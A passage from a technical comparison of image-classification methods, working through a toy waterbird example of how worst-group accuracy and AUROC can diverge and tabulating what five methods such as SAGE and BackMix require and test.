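| Waterbird on land | wrong, 0.80 | right, 0.55 | wrong, 0.75 |
| Empty lake (unknown) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Cat (unknown) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
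| **Worst-group accuracy** | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| **AUROC** | 75% | 63% | 100% |

The new prompt corrects the only wrong name, that of the waterbird on land. AUROC still falls, because the classifier is less confident in the right name than it was in the wrong one, and the cat now scores higher than the waterbird. Adding "lake" makes AUROC perfect but leaves the waterbird misnamed. OSCR would not reflect the new prompt's correction either. It stays at 63% because the corrected image does not score higher than either unknown image.

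The caution about LMC's AUROC gains therefore applies in reverse to SAGE, whose worst-group accuracy could rise without SAGE getting better at rejecting pictures of unknown objects. A test of both worst-group accuracy and rejection would need known objects on typical and unusual backgrounds, and unknown objects on the same backgrounds. The COCO experiment by Wang, Mu and colleagues is the closest to such a test among those used for the five methods below.

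| Method | What it must have beforehand | Trains a model | Rejects unknown classes | Test varies the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionCLIP | Class names and the relevant contexts | No | No | Yes, background and gender |
| SAGE | Class names and a set of templates | No | No | Yes, background, gender and style |
| BackMix | Labelled pictures of the known classes | Yes | Yes | Yes, background |
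| AutoBackSwap | Labelled pictures, a few hundred of them with the object marked | Yes | No | Yes, background |
| SUFF with BGAT | Class names and an unlabelled collection that includes unknown objects | No | Yes | Only the style of the pictures |
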